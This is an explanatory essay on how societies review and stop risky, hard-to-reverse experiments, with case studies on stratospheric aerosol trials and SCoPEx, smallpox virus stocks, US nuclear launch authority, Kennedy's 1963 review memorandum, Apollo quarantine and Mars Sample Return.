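Aerosols pose nearly the opposite problem. A small release into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, is easy to contain because it disperses and falls out without multiplying, but what people most want to know is hard to measure.

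A balloon can release a plume of particles and measure how large they grow, how they mix with the air and how they react with other chemicals. Computer models of planetary cooling depend on these details, some of which are very uncertain. But a plume cannot show what a full programme would do to the monsoon. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to take measurements of this kind. C2G's *An important opportunity to engage with SAI research governance* quotes the project's website as saying that the experiment was "not a test of solar geoengineering per se".

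Natural variation in the climate makes the effects of larger tests hard to detect. Suppose that global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, that the years are independent and that there is no other trend. To detect a cooling of *d* °C with reasonable confidence, scientists would need about 8 × (0.1/*d*)² years of data from before a programme and the same number from during it. A cooling of 0.1 °C would take eight years of data from each period. A cooling of 0.01 °C would take 800, because a signal ten times weaker needs a hundred times as much data. Changes in regional rainfall are even harder to detect. If their signal were five times weaker, relative to natural variation, than that of the 0.1 °C cooling, scientists would need 200 years of data from each period.

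Volcanic eruptions, like the cosmic rays in the collider reviews, are natural experiments that provide some evidence. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by roughly half a degree after it erupted in 1991, an effect that would have been unacceptable in a deliberate trial. But an eruption delivers a single pulse that fades within a few years, so it is a poor guide to fifty years of continuous spraying.

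### Why an aerosol programme is hard to leave

Stopping a large spraying programme is dangerous because the particles leave the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Spraying does not remove the gas, so the warming it masks grows every year that people keep emitting. UC Santa Cruz (2024) warns that if a programme suddenly stopped or failed, warming could be even faster than without it.

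Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2 °C a decade, and a spraying programme cancels this warming for fifty years, offsetting 1 °C in total. If spraying stopped and most of that warming returned within ten years, the planet would warm about five times as fast as it would have without the programme, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt. After one year, the programme would be offsetting only 0.02 °C and could stop at once. The programme therefore becomes much harder to end over time, even though the particles remain just as short-lived.

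The usual answer to the danger of stopping suddenly is to phase out the spraying slowly. Doing so over fifty years would add 0.2 °C a decade to any other warming. Since the particles take months to fall, other countries would also have some time to take over if one operator failed. This is a good answer to a single accident but a weaker one to a long war or a collapse in cooperation, because a slow phase-out requires somebody to keep spraying competently for decades. A stopping rule for a large programme would have to specify how fast to reduce the spraying and who must continue it during the phase-out.

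A middle stage may still be useful. In the example, cooling the planet by 0.1 °C would be detectable in eight years, and ending the programme abruptly would bring back only about five years' worth of ordinary warming. Capping the programme at that level would test its effect on global temperature while leaving it practical to stop. It would not establish the effect on rainfall soon enough to be useful.

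### The review of SCoPEx

SCoPEx never carried out a release. Frank Keutsch and David Keith, the Harvard professors behind it, planned to use a propelled balloon to study aerosols in a small part of the stratosphere. In 2019 Harvard set up an external committee to advise the vice provost for research on whether the experiment should go ahead and under what conditions.

In spring 2021, environmental groups asked Swedish officials and the Swedish Space Corporation to halt the first balloon flight, planned for that summer. MIT's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021) reports that the committee then recommended suspending the flight. The team suspended all work on the project in August 2023, and in March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it. Frumkin and Peng's *Harvard geoengineering project abandoned* dates the original idea to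 ten years earlier.

In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock praise the committee's work but don't say why the experiment ended. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The team never released any aerosol, so it had no plume measurements that could have shown the experiment was unsafe.

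Some concluded from this that nobody can govern even a small experiment well. A former co-chair of the committee rejects that view in Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* and calls parts of the committee's work a foundation for later reviews. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), committee members argue that standardised or centralised rules, set up before a proposal arrives, can lessen such tensions. They are partly defending their own work, but the argument is plausible. Harvard set up a committee to review one experiment after the researchers had designed it, and the Swedish opponents had no formal part in the decision, so they had to rely on public pressure.

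Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's geoengineering research programme, makes a different complaint in Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*. He says that responsible researchers who withdraw leave room for irresponsible ones. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* gives this some support. Visible experiments have met strong resistance and some have been cancelled, while similar work has gone ahead in less visible settings and more money is entering the field. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. That year Stardust, a private start-up developing its own reflective particles, said it had raised $60 million.

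Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) explains that a non-binding decision under the biodiversity convention concerns geoengineering projects with significant cross-border effects, which leaves room for small field research. Smith (2025), in *Field Experiments*, expects further progress to require state-sponsored field tests, which other countries would find hard to deter. A voluntary review may therefore shift the work to people who opt out of it.

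### Effects that appear only at full scale

Even a well-run series of trials can miss a serious harm because the harm is rare. If an effect strikes one site in 10,000, a trial at 1,000 sites has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Other harms depend on the scale of the release. A fall in mosquito numbers around one village may not harm predators that can feed in the next valley, but those predators would have no mosquitoes to eat there if the insects vanished everywhere. The National Academies also warn of unexpected effects when modified organisms spread into new areas.

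Successful trials can even raise the probability of a harm they cannot detect. Suppose a project has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a 10 per cent chance of a harm that small trials would always reveal and a 10 per cent chance of a harm that appears only at full scale. If every trial goes well, the results rule out the first harm and raise the chance that the project is safe to 89 per cent, but they also raise the chance of the hidden harm from 10 to 11 per cent. A regulator who has watched five successful trials may be much more confident in the project's safety than these figures justify.

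Staging is still defensible because it removes half the danger in this example, whereas skipping the trials would remove none. For the rest, reviewers need other evidence, such as natural cases, computer models and arguments from known mechanisms, which they should examine as closely as they would for a project that allowed no trial. They can also slow the later expansions, so that a delayed effect has time to appear before the next one. This helps with aerosols, because operators can hold spraying at one level for years, but much less with a drive, which continues to spread while people study it.

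### Pressure to continue

Each successful stage also makes it harder to stop. By the third trial, a company has built factories, scientists have staked their careers on the result, and officials have signed several favourable reports. Money already spent should not affect the decision, but people find it hard to write off. A better reason to continue is that people may have come to depend on the trial. If it has reduced malaria in a district, ending it may lead to deaths there.

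The Burkina Faso project and SCoPEx showed little sign of unstoppable momentum. The first ended a week after a successful release, and the second ended before its first flight. But both were small and had powerful or determined opponents, and few people depended on them. A cooling programme that had protected harvests for twenty years would have far more supporters, who could argue that stopping it risked sudden warming.

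Stopping rules help when they are written at the start because nobody yet knows whom a decision to stop would disappoint. They work better if the people who apply them have no stake in the project and must publish their reasons for any exception. The sponsor can also maintain the alternatives to the project. WHO advises communities hosting mosquito trials to keep using their other protection, such as bed nets, because the new mosquitoes may not work. A regulator can then end the trial without leaving the community unprotected.

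## Defaults, deadlines and emergencies

A series of trials can take decades, and the people in charge may never agree on the last step. Until they do, the procedure's default applies. The US Food and Drug Administration uses two opposite defaults. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people submits its plan, and if the agency does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin. This trial is small, and the agency can still halt it. A company that wants to sell the drug, which millions of people may then use, must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes.

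### The burden of proof

Arguments about defaults often involve the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed on a mild version, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. They can still decide that a measure costs too much.

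Stronger versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, places it on whoever proposes an activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature had already gone further in 1982: activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed if their possible harms are not fully understood.

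In the lake example, Principle 15 would let the council keep the carp out without proof that they would do damage. Under the Wingspread version, the village would have to show that carp are safe. Under the Charter, the carp would probably never leave the pond, because they would have to stay there as long as anyone had an unanswered question about them.

Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option when each one carries risks. For example, they rule out cooling the planet with aerosols, which might disrupt the monsoon, and also letting it warm, which might kill people in heatwaves. He thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at only some of the risks, usually the ones that are easiest to picture.

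Sunstein proposed two narrower rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). If a harm would be irreversible, society should pay extra to keep its options open, for much the same reasons Arrow and Fisher gave. If a harm could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that this does not cost too much. The second rule clearly favors leaving Martian rocks on Mars, since the worst result would be a loss of scientific knowledge. It is less useful for aerosols, because the worst outcome may be catastrophic whether or not they are used.

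Defenders of the older principle reply that it can be applied less crudely. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner (2006) would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only when probabilities are unreliable, the riskier options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. He also considers only realistic outcomes.

Steel (2014) argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that any standard of evidence that can stop an activity must also apply to the precaution. If a merely conceivable harm is enough to keep carp out of the lake, a conceivable harm from the weed is enough to forbid keeping them out. The council should then raise the standard until the principle no longer forbids both adding the carp and keeping them out. Suppose biologists have watched carp ruin similar lakes, but nobody has seen weed do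 so. If the council counts only harms documented in similar lakes, it can consistently exclude the carp.

This works when the evidence clearly favors one side. If the evidence is about equally good on both sides, no standard of proof will settle the question, and the council still has to weigh the harms. A more practical reason to put the burden on the applicant, which does not assume that inaction is safe, is that the applicant is best placed to study the project. If nobody has to prove anything, the studies may not get done.

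### Bias towards the status quo

People may favour the status quo just because it is the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate for filling in a questionnaire and could then swap. About 90 per cent of each group kept what they had. If the students had chosen by taste alone, the share who ended up with a mug should have been about the same in both groups.

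Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that people could raise or lower. Someone who thinks that raising it would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level happens to be best. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a treatment that would make people more intelligent. Few of its opponents would want everyone to be slightly less intelligent, and it would be quite a coincidence if the current level were ideal.

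A second version of the test addresses a possible objection that the change itself is costly or dangerous. Suppose a poison in the water will lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe treatment would permanently raise it by just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise unless somebody prevents it. Anyone who would let it rise apparently has no objection to the higher level.

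In the lake example, suppose carp had always lived there and a disease was about to kill them. Villagers who would pay to save those carp but refuse to introduce any now would have to explain the difference. They might say that if the lake had always had carp, they would know how it behaves with them. That is a good answer, and it limits how useful the test is for unprecedented actions, because only the status quo has a track record.

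### The smallpox stocks

The default is usually to leave things alone, and the irreversible act is a change from that default. With smallpox, the default is to keep a dangerous virus, and the irreversible act is to destroy it.

The World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states vote, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories still hold the virus, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Russia. WHO first planned to dispose of these stocks in 1993 but gave way to pressure from the United States and other developed countries, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the Assembly set a date for destruction, but it has repeatedly postponed it, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*

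In 1996, the destruction of the smallpox virus was set for June 1999. As that date approached, the World Health Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. The research was still unfinished in 2002, and the Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention". This time members set no end date, and agreed to choose one when the research results allowed a consensus.

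That changed the default. Under the 1999 decision, permission to keep the virus would expire unless the members renewed it. Since 2002, it has continued unless they agree to end it, and a fairly small group of countries can block a consensus.

In 2005 the Assembly again decided not to destroy the stocks yet, according to Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*. In 2007 it asked for a major review of the research, and it considered that review in 2011, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). The members then reaffirmed their earlier decisions and spent two days arguing about timing. The United States proposed a five-year delay, Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed, and the Assembly settled on a three-year delay, as the health policy organisation KFF reports. In 2014 the members could not agree on a date. Before the 2024 Assembly, WHO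 invited them to consider whether and how the research should continue. The virus was still in Atlanta when WHO inspectors visited in the spring of 2026.

Retention does have conditions. A committee with members from every WHO region, first convened in 1999, oversees all research with the live virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. No laboratory other than the two repositories may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. WHO inspects the repositories every two years. At the 2026 visit to Atlanta, it found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to make some improvements.

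The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that scientists need it to develop drugs and vaccines in case someone releases smallpox on purpose. In Ferber's *Smallpox debate flares again*, Cathy Laughlin, a virologist at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, says that both an antiviral drug and a safer vaccine would be harder to develop without it. US regulators later approved a smallpox drug in 2018 and a safer vaccine in 2019. This weakens the argument but doesn't end it, because there is always a better vaccine to develop.

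The argument for destroying the smallpox stocks is that the virus might escape. Smallpox killed about a quarter to a third of the people it infected, and many people now lack immunity because vaccination has stopped. The last person to die of it, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Suppose, for illustration, that the two stocks have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak. A three-year postponement would add a risk of 0.3 per cent, which may look tolerable at every vote, but over the 33 years since the first disposal date the risk would come to just over 3 per cent.

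Two later events complicate both arguments. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on a US government campus near Washington, so destroying the official stocks might not remove the last of the virus. Then Canadian researchers built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. A capable laboratory could probably rebuild smallpox in the same way. Destroying the stocks is therefore less final than it looked in 1993 and offers less protection.

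Bostrom and Ord's test can be applied here by imagining that both laboratories had destroyed their stocks in 1993. It is hard to imagine a majority of the Assembly now asking one of them to rebuild the virus so that research could continue. A supporter of retention could fairly reply that rebuilding the virus would spread dangerous skills, while keeping it does not. Still, some of the support for retention probably comes from the fact that the virus is already there.

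A stricter deadline might not have changed the outcome. If permission had lapsed in 2002, someone would still have had to destroy the vials, and the two governments that held them wanted to keep them. A default like this works only if the party that must carry it out is willing or can be compelled.

### Who can order a nuclear launch

The smallpox decision has been pending for decades, but a US president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide how to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

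This sole authority began as a restraint on the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. President Truman had played little part in the orders for the first two bombs. When the director of the Manhattan Project reported that a third would soon be ready, the army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it "without express authority from the President". In 1948, during a dispute over military custody of the bombs, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council made the president's authority formal policy.

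The reason for the rule later changed from preventing use to allowing fast use. A missile from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half as long. Officers would need some of that time to detect the attack, brief the president and pass on the order. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The president does not have to decide that quickly, since missile submarines would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later.

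Everyone else who handles the weapons works under strict checks. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes those that President Kennedy's administration introduced. Coded locks prevent unauthorised use, staff undergo vetting, and nobody may be alone with a weapon. These measures help ensure that no weapon goes off without the president's order, but they do not check whether the order is wise.

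Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Officials have occasionally improvised a further check. Shortly before President Nixon resigned in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military not to act on any emergency order from the president without informing him or the secretary of state. Kos and Gibbons note that Schlesinger had no legal power to enforce this, so it is unclear what would have happened in a crisis.

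A system with one decision-maker also needs a default for when that person is dead or out of reach. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to contact him. In 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Knight-Boyle also describes standing orders, in force until 1968, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever of them had attacked. Every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended changing these orders, and he did. The last formal advance permission seems to have ended in 1992, by which time better communications had made commanders less likely to lose contact with the president.

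### Requiring a second consent

Members of Congress have proposed several limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the No First Use Act would make it US policy never to use them first, while the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would let the president do so only with the approval of Congress, through a declaration of war. A third bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025, would require the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". A brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute, mentions other schemes in which a cabinet member or congressional leader would hold a second key.

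The brief also records the main objection, that requiring a second official's consent could delay the response to an attack and make adversaries and allies less sure that the United States would respond at all. If the president and the second official each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being reached in time, the chance of reaching both would be only 81 per cent. An enemy might also try to kill the second official first.

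Supporters of reform reply that a second consent should be required only for first use. Both sides agree there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. A president considering the first nuclear strike in a war, with no attack on the way, usually has hours or days to decide.

This answers most of the objection about delay but leaves a problem with allies. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that countries under US protection want it to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them. If the enemy has used only conventional weapons, that is a promise of first use, and requiring a second consent makes it less certain. How much this matters depends on how likely the enemy thinks a nuclear reply is. Suppose an attacker would lose 20 times what it hoped to gain if there were a nuclear reply. It should then be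 deterred if it puts the chance of a reply above 5 per cent. Lowering its estimate from 50 per cent to 40 would make no difference, but lowering it from 6 to 4 would. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

In the roundtable *Nuclear First-Use and Presidential Authority* (Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, 2019), Rachel Whitlark rejects limits on the president's authority to order nuclear launches, while Nina Tannenwald wants the United States to renounce first use altogether. There is also a constitutional question about how far Congress can restrict the commander-in-chief.

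Kos and Gibbons found that no president has seriously contemplated a nuclear first strike on another nuclear-armed state, and think that carrying the responsibility alone may have a sobering effect. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues give this some support, since participants sometimes held back to avoid sole responsibility for a disaster. If two officials had to agree, each might rely on the other's judgement. But 80 years without such a strike is still consistent with a chance of almost 4 per cent a year, by the same arithmetic as for the bridge and the 300 lorries.

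If the president could turn to any of five cabinet members as the second official, one would almost certainly be within reach. But the president could also keep asking until someone agreed, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Naming a single official with one deputy would leave the president fewer people to ask, but they would be harder to reach. The second official should also not owe their job to the president. The 2025 bill is weak on this point because the president can dismiss the defence secretary.

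Dumbacher thinks the bills are unlikely to pass. The Pentagon is reportedly revising its guidance to emphasise battlefield weapons and limited strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. A president considering a limited first use during a long conventional war would have time to get a second consent.

### Emergency exceptions

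A procedure without exceptions may be fatal in an emergency, but a loosely written exception can make the rule ineffective. The 2025 bill waives the certificate in a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or when early-warning systems detect the launch of a missile that would hit the United States or an ally. The missile need not be nuclear, so a single conventional missile on course for South Korea would free the president from the requirement, and a false alarm might too. A narrower exception could require several missiles and confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor.

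A restraint is also weak if the party it binds decides when the exceptions apply. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent. The agreement lapsed after the war, and Truman refused to replace it with a firm commitment. Knight-Boyle quotes the vaguer promises that followed. Joint decisions on using bases in Britain would depend on "the circumstances prevailing at the time", and in 1962 the two countries told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits", which left the president to judge in a crisis whether there was time.

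National emergency powers raise the same problem. In the United States, the president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end one over a veto. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent. Courts can also rule on whether the declaration was valid. These rules make a permanent emergency harder to sustain. The World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, could similarly have required a larger majority for each renewal of smallpox research.

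Under the 2025 bill, the certificate must be no more than seven days old when the strike takes place. This prevents a president from getting approval in a quiet month and using it in a crisis the following year, when the facts may be different.

Courts and parliaments can undo much of what a government does in an ordinary emergency, but a review after a missile launch or a gene drive release would come too late. One solution is to limit emergency powers to reversible steps. A president could send up bombers on an uncertain warning and recall them an hour later, but could not recall a missile. Dumbacher describes a similar proposal, in which a president under attack would decide to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set hour. She doubts that the military would adopt it, because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

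The restriction is less of a problem when the emergency calls for a rescue. If an official had been able to order the capture of the last Christmas Island pipistrelles immediately and defend the decision to the expert group afterwards, some bats might have died in captivity, but the group could still have ordered the survivors' release.

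## How one government approves risky experiments

The launch and drug rules each cover a single kind of decision. In April 1963 President Kennedy approved a more general procedure for any large US government experiment that might damage the environment. The White House's short *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963) sets out the procedure. NASA later planned the return of rocks from Mars under the memorandum's successor.

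### Two experiments in space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The electrical pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Fast electrons from the explosion stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, some for years, and damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1. Two months earlier President Kennedy had told reporters that James Van Allen, the physicist who discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, did not expect the test to affect the belts.

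The US military started Project West Ford to create a radio link that an enemy could not cut. Researchers planned to put hundreds of millions of copper needles, each less than two centimetres long, into orbit to reflect the signals. Astronomers in several countries protested that the needles would interfere with their observations. The needles failed to spread out on the first attempt, in 1961, but did so on the second, in May 1963, a few weeks after Kennedy issued the memorandum. Most fell back to Earth within a few years, and the interference was not as bad as the astronomers had feared.

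People abroad had reason to complain about both experiments before anyone knew that officials had been too optimistic about the bomb and critics too pessimistic about the needles.

### The steps Kennedy required

1. The head of the agency proposing an experiment tells the president's science adviser early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it.
2. The agency writes a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects.
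3. The science adviser checks that the agency has properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm. If the information is inadequate, the adviser can ask the agency for more studies or carry out an independent one.
4. The adviser recommends a decision to the president.
5. An experiment that may have significant or long-lasting adverse effects cannot go ahead without the president's prior approval.
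6. After approval, the government explains the experiment to the public early and widely, as far as national security allows.

The trigger covers large experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the environment, and those that could lead people at home or abroad to allege such effects, even if the agency is confident that they would be wrong. An agency sure that its needles were harmless would still have had to report them. Including allegations partly solves the trigger problem, because an agency can often tell that people will object long before it can tell whether they are right.

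The trigger has gaps, though. The agency head still makes the first judgement, and an experiment that nobody has thought to object to could escape review. The words "large-scale" could also exclude a small release of gene-drive mosquitoes.

The most dangerous experiments do not go ahead unless the president approves them. For experiments whose only risk is unfounded allegations, the wording leaves some doubt about whether the president must approve them or only receives a recommendation. Kennedy named no penalty for ignoring the procedure, but he had little need for one because he could dismiss most of the officials it bound and block their budgets. The memorandum did not cover private companies or foreign governments, over which he had no such power.

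Experiments with major implications for national security, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere, followed a different procedure. The agency had to notify the science adviser and the national security adviser, and the national security adviser would decide case by case how to review the experiment. The kind of test that had just damaged other countries' satellites therefore had the least predictable review. A fixed procedure might have been too slow for some military experiments, but Starfish Prime was planned in advance, so there was time to examine it.

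If an experiment might do harm outside the United States, the government could ask the National Academy of Sciences or international bodies for their views, but it didn't have to. The science adviser recommended whether to ask after talking to the State Department and the sponsoring agency, so the sponsor had some influence over whether outsiders saw its plans.

### Quarantine for Apollo

The Apollo programme raised the possibility that astronauts would bring back microbes from the Moon. Few scientists expected to find life there, but nobody had yet tested a lunar rock. The government created the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which included representatives of NASA, the National Academy of Sciences, and the departments responsible for farming, public health and wildlife. It worked under a 1967 agreement between its members. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment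 of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), the committee took an active part in overseeing the Lunar Receiving Laboratory and the release of samples.

NASA built the laboratory in Houston to hold the astronauts, their spacecraft and the rocks. Its other jobs included testing the samples for biological hazards and doing urgent scientific work (Harrington, *Mars Sample Return Planning*, 2022). The astronauts were to stay isolated for three weeks after leaving the Moon, while technicians exposed mice, plants and other organisms to lunar dust and looked for signs of disease.

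Containment was weakest at splashdown, before the crew reached Houston. When Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific on 24 July 1969, the safest course for the biosphere would have been to lift the closed capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew inside. NASA thought this too dangerous for the astronauts because a crane might drop them. Instead, a diver opened the hatch at sea and threw in isolation suits. The crew put them on, climbed into a raft and wiped themselves down with disinfectant. Any lunar dust floating in the cabin could have escaped into the air or the ocean when the hatch opened.

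Other breaches followed. Gloves on the laboratory's sealed cabinets leaked, and exposed workers had to join the quarantine. The astronaut Buzz Aldrin recalled seeing ants crawl in and out of the trailer where the crew spent their first days back.

None of this did any harm, because the Moon turned out to be lifeless, but that also meant the missions could not show whether the quarantine worked. NASA dropped it after Apollo 14. A careful committee had approved the plan, yet NASA opened its main barrier for a few minutes, for an understandable reason. The reviewers needed to settle before launch whether crew safety or containment would take priority if the two conflicted.

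### The 1977 directive

In December 1977 President Carter issued a new version, PD/NSC-25. According to the National Academies, an agency planning an experiment that could seriously affect Earth's environment must first submit an environmental impact statement. It then seeks approval from the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who consults the chair of the government's environmental council. Consulting scientific bodies abroad remains optional.

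The directive mainly dealt with launching nuclear power systems into space. According to the American Institute of Physics, the directive effectively required the president to approve every such launch, with the White House science office controlling which requests reached the president. In 2019 a new policy replaced this part of the directive with several levels of review, depending on the risk.

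The part covering material from other planets has changed much less. In 2018 the National Academies called the directive "out of date", because it left out federal agencies that should now take part and did not clearly explain how agencies should work together. For *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (2019), Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues talked to more than 50 people in the field for the White House and heard similar complaints. Some wanted to ban the return of any material that might contain life until somebody had shown that the danger was low enough. Others wanted the samples, but thought the government had not prepared adequate containment or a clear approval process.

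The White House's *National Strategy for Planetary Protection* (2021) made a programme for such returns one of its objectives. But in December 2025, 48 years after the directive, a NASA engineer still described the executive branch's review process as "in development".

### How safe a Martian sample has to be

Mars Sample Return was a joint plan by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) to collect tubes that the Perseverance rover had filled with rock and soil. A lander would pick up the tubes and launch them into orbit around Mars, and a second spacecraft would carry them to Earth in a sealed container. The outside of the container had to stay clean so that no loose Martian dust reached Earth. A capsule would bring the container down in the Utah desert, and a laboratory with the highest level of biological containment would open it.

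Harrington, who led NASA's planning for the care of the samples, gives several reasons to think the hazard is very low. Radiation and a lack of water make it unlikely that anything lives where the rover has drilled. Martian microbes would not have evolved to infect people, and most of the Earth would be inhospitable to them. Rocks knocked off Mars by impacts have also been landing here throughout the Earth's history, and some arrived quickly enough to avoid being sterilised on the way.

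The argument from meteorites resembles the cosmic-ray argument for colliders and has a similar gap. An impact violent enough to throw a rock off Mars is hard on anything living inside it, whereas a microbe in a sealed tube would have a gentle journey. Harrington does not claim that the evidence excludes harm, and NASA planned to contain the samples because harm remained possible.

Sterilising everything before it reached Earth would remove most of the danger but also prevent much of the planned research. Scientists could still do about 72 per cent of the studies of how the rocks had interacted with water and air, but only about 14 per cent of the studies looking for chemical traces of life.

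NASA's technical standard accepts a chance of less than one in a million, in each phase of the mission, that unsterilised material escapes. It does not require that figure. Clement (2025), in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, explains that the mission team did not think it could show compliance with one probability in every phase. The team proposed three standards instead:

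- For hazards that engineers could only analyse, such as stray dust, they would aim for a very low probability of release, for example one in 100 million.
- For physical containers, they would show that the seals survived extreme landings, including some with a probability of about one in a million.
- For systems that could not meet either standard, because of weight limits or conditions in space, they would use the best available technology.

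The third standard sets no limit on the risk. Even the best container that a rocket can lift may not be safe enough, and a regulator who accepts it is basing the tolerable level of danger on engineering constraints.

These figures are also chances of release, not of disaster. Suppose each of four phases has a one-in-a-million chance of a leak, leaked material has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing live microbes, and such microbes would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is about 0.03 deaths. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that the engineers have made a serious mistake that makes the chance of a leak 1 in 10, the expected toll rises to about 8. That is still small, but it depends far more on the two guesses about Martian life than on the engineering.

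In 2004 NASA's Genesis capsule, carrying harmless particles from the Sun, hit the Utah desert at about 300 kilometres an hour and broke open. Its parachutes had not opened because engineers had installed their trigger switches backwards. The Mars team planned a capsule that could land safely without a parachute, which removes that particular failure.

*Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) reports a three-step protocol for deciding whether samples could leave the laboratory after landing, from a team that NASA and ESA assembled. The steps would be to look for microbes, determine whether they were alive or had been recently, and use a statistical framework to judge whether the samples were safe to release. An earlier framework considered only carbon-based life, which is reasonable given what biologists know how to detect, but a reviewer should ask the team to defend that choice.

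### When the review has to happen

Kennedy wanted notice early enough to cancel an experiment. For Mars Sample Return, it is hard to say when that would have been. Perseverance began filling tubes in September 2021, and NASA published a draft environmental statement in November 2022. A critic could fairly say that the mission began before the review and that each filled tube made refusal more awkward. NASA maintained in its documents that it had not made a final decision to bring the samples to Earth.

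NASA had a good defence, since a tube on Mars cannot contaminate the Earth and can stay there indefinitely. The danger begins much later, so a late review could still have prevented it. The problem was that the money already spent would have put pressure on reviewers to let the project continue.

The last chance for a formal review comes surprisingly early. Clement, an engineer on the mission, told the National Academies in December 2025 that reviews in its final phases "may not be practicable". The spacecraft would approach the Earth at about 12 kilometres a second. Controllers would have four days between aiming it at the Earth and releasing the capsule, or as little as 50 hours on a compressed schedule. If they missed the first release, they would have one more chance a day and a half later.

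Clement therefore proposed finishing the review before the spacecraft left Mars orbit. By then the team would know whether the container had sealed properly, and the spacecraft could still wait for a later departure. Approval would depend on conditions that controllers would check on the way home, such as an accurate trajectory and a spacecraft in working order. If they decided not to release the capsule, the spacecraft would fly past the Earth and the samples would stay in orbit around the Sun.

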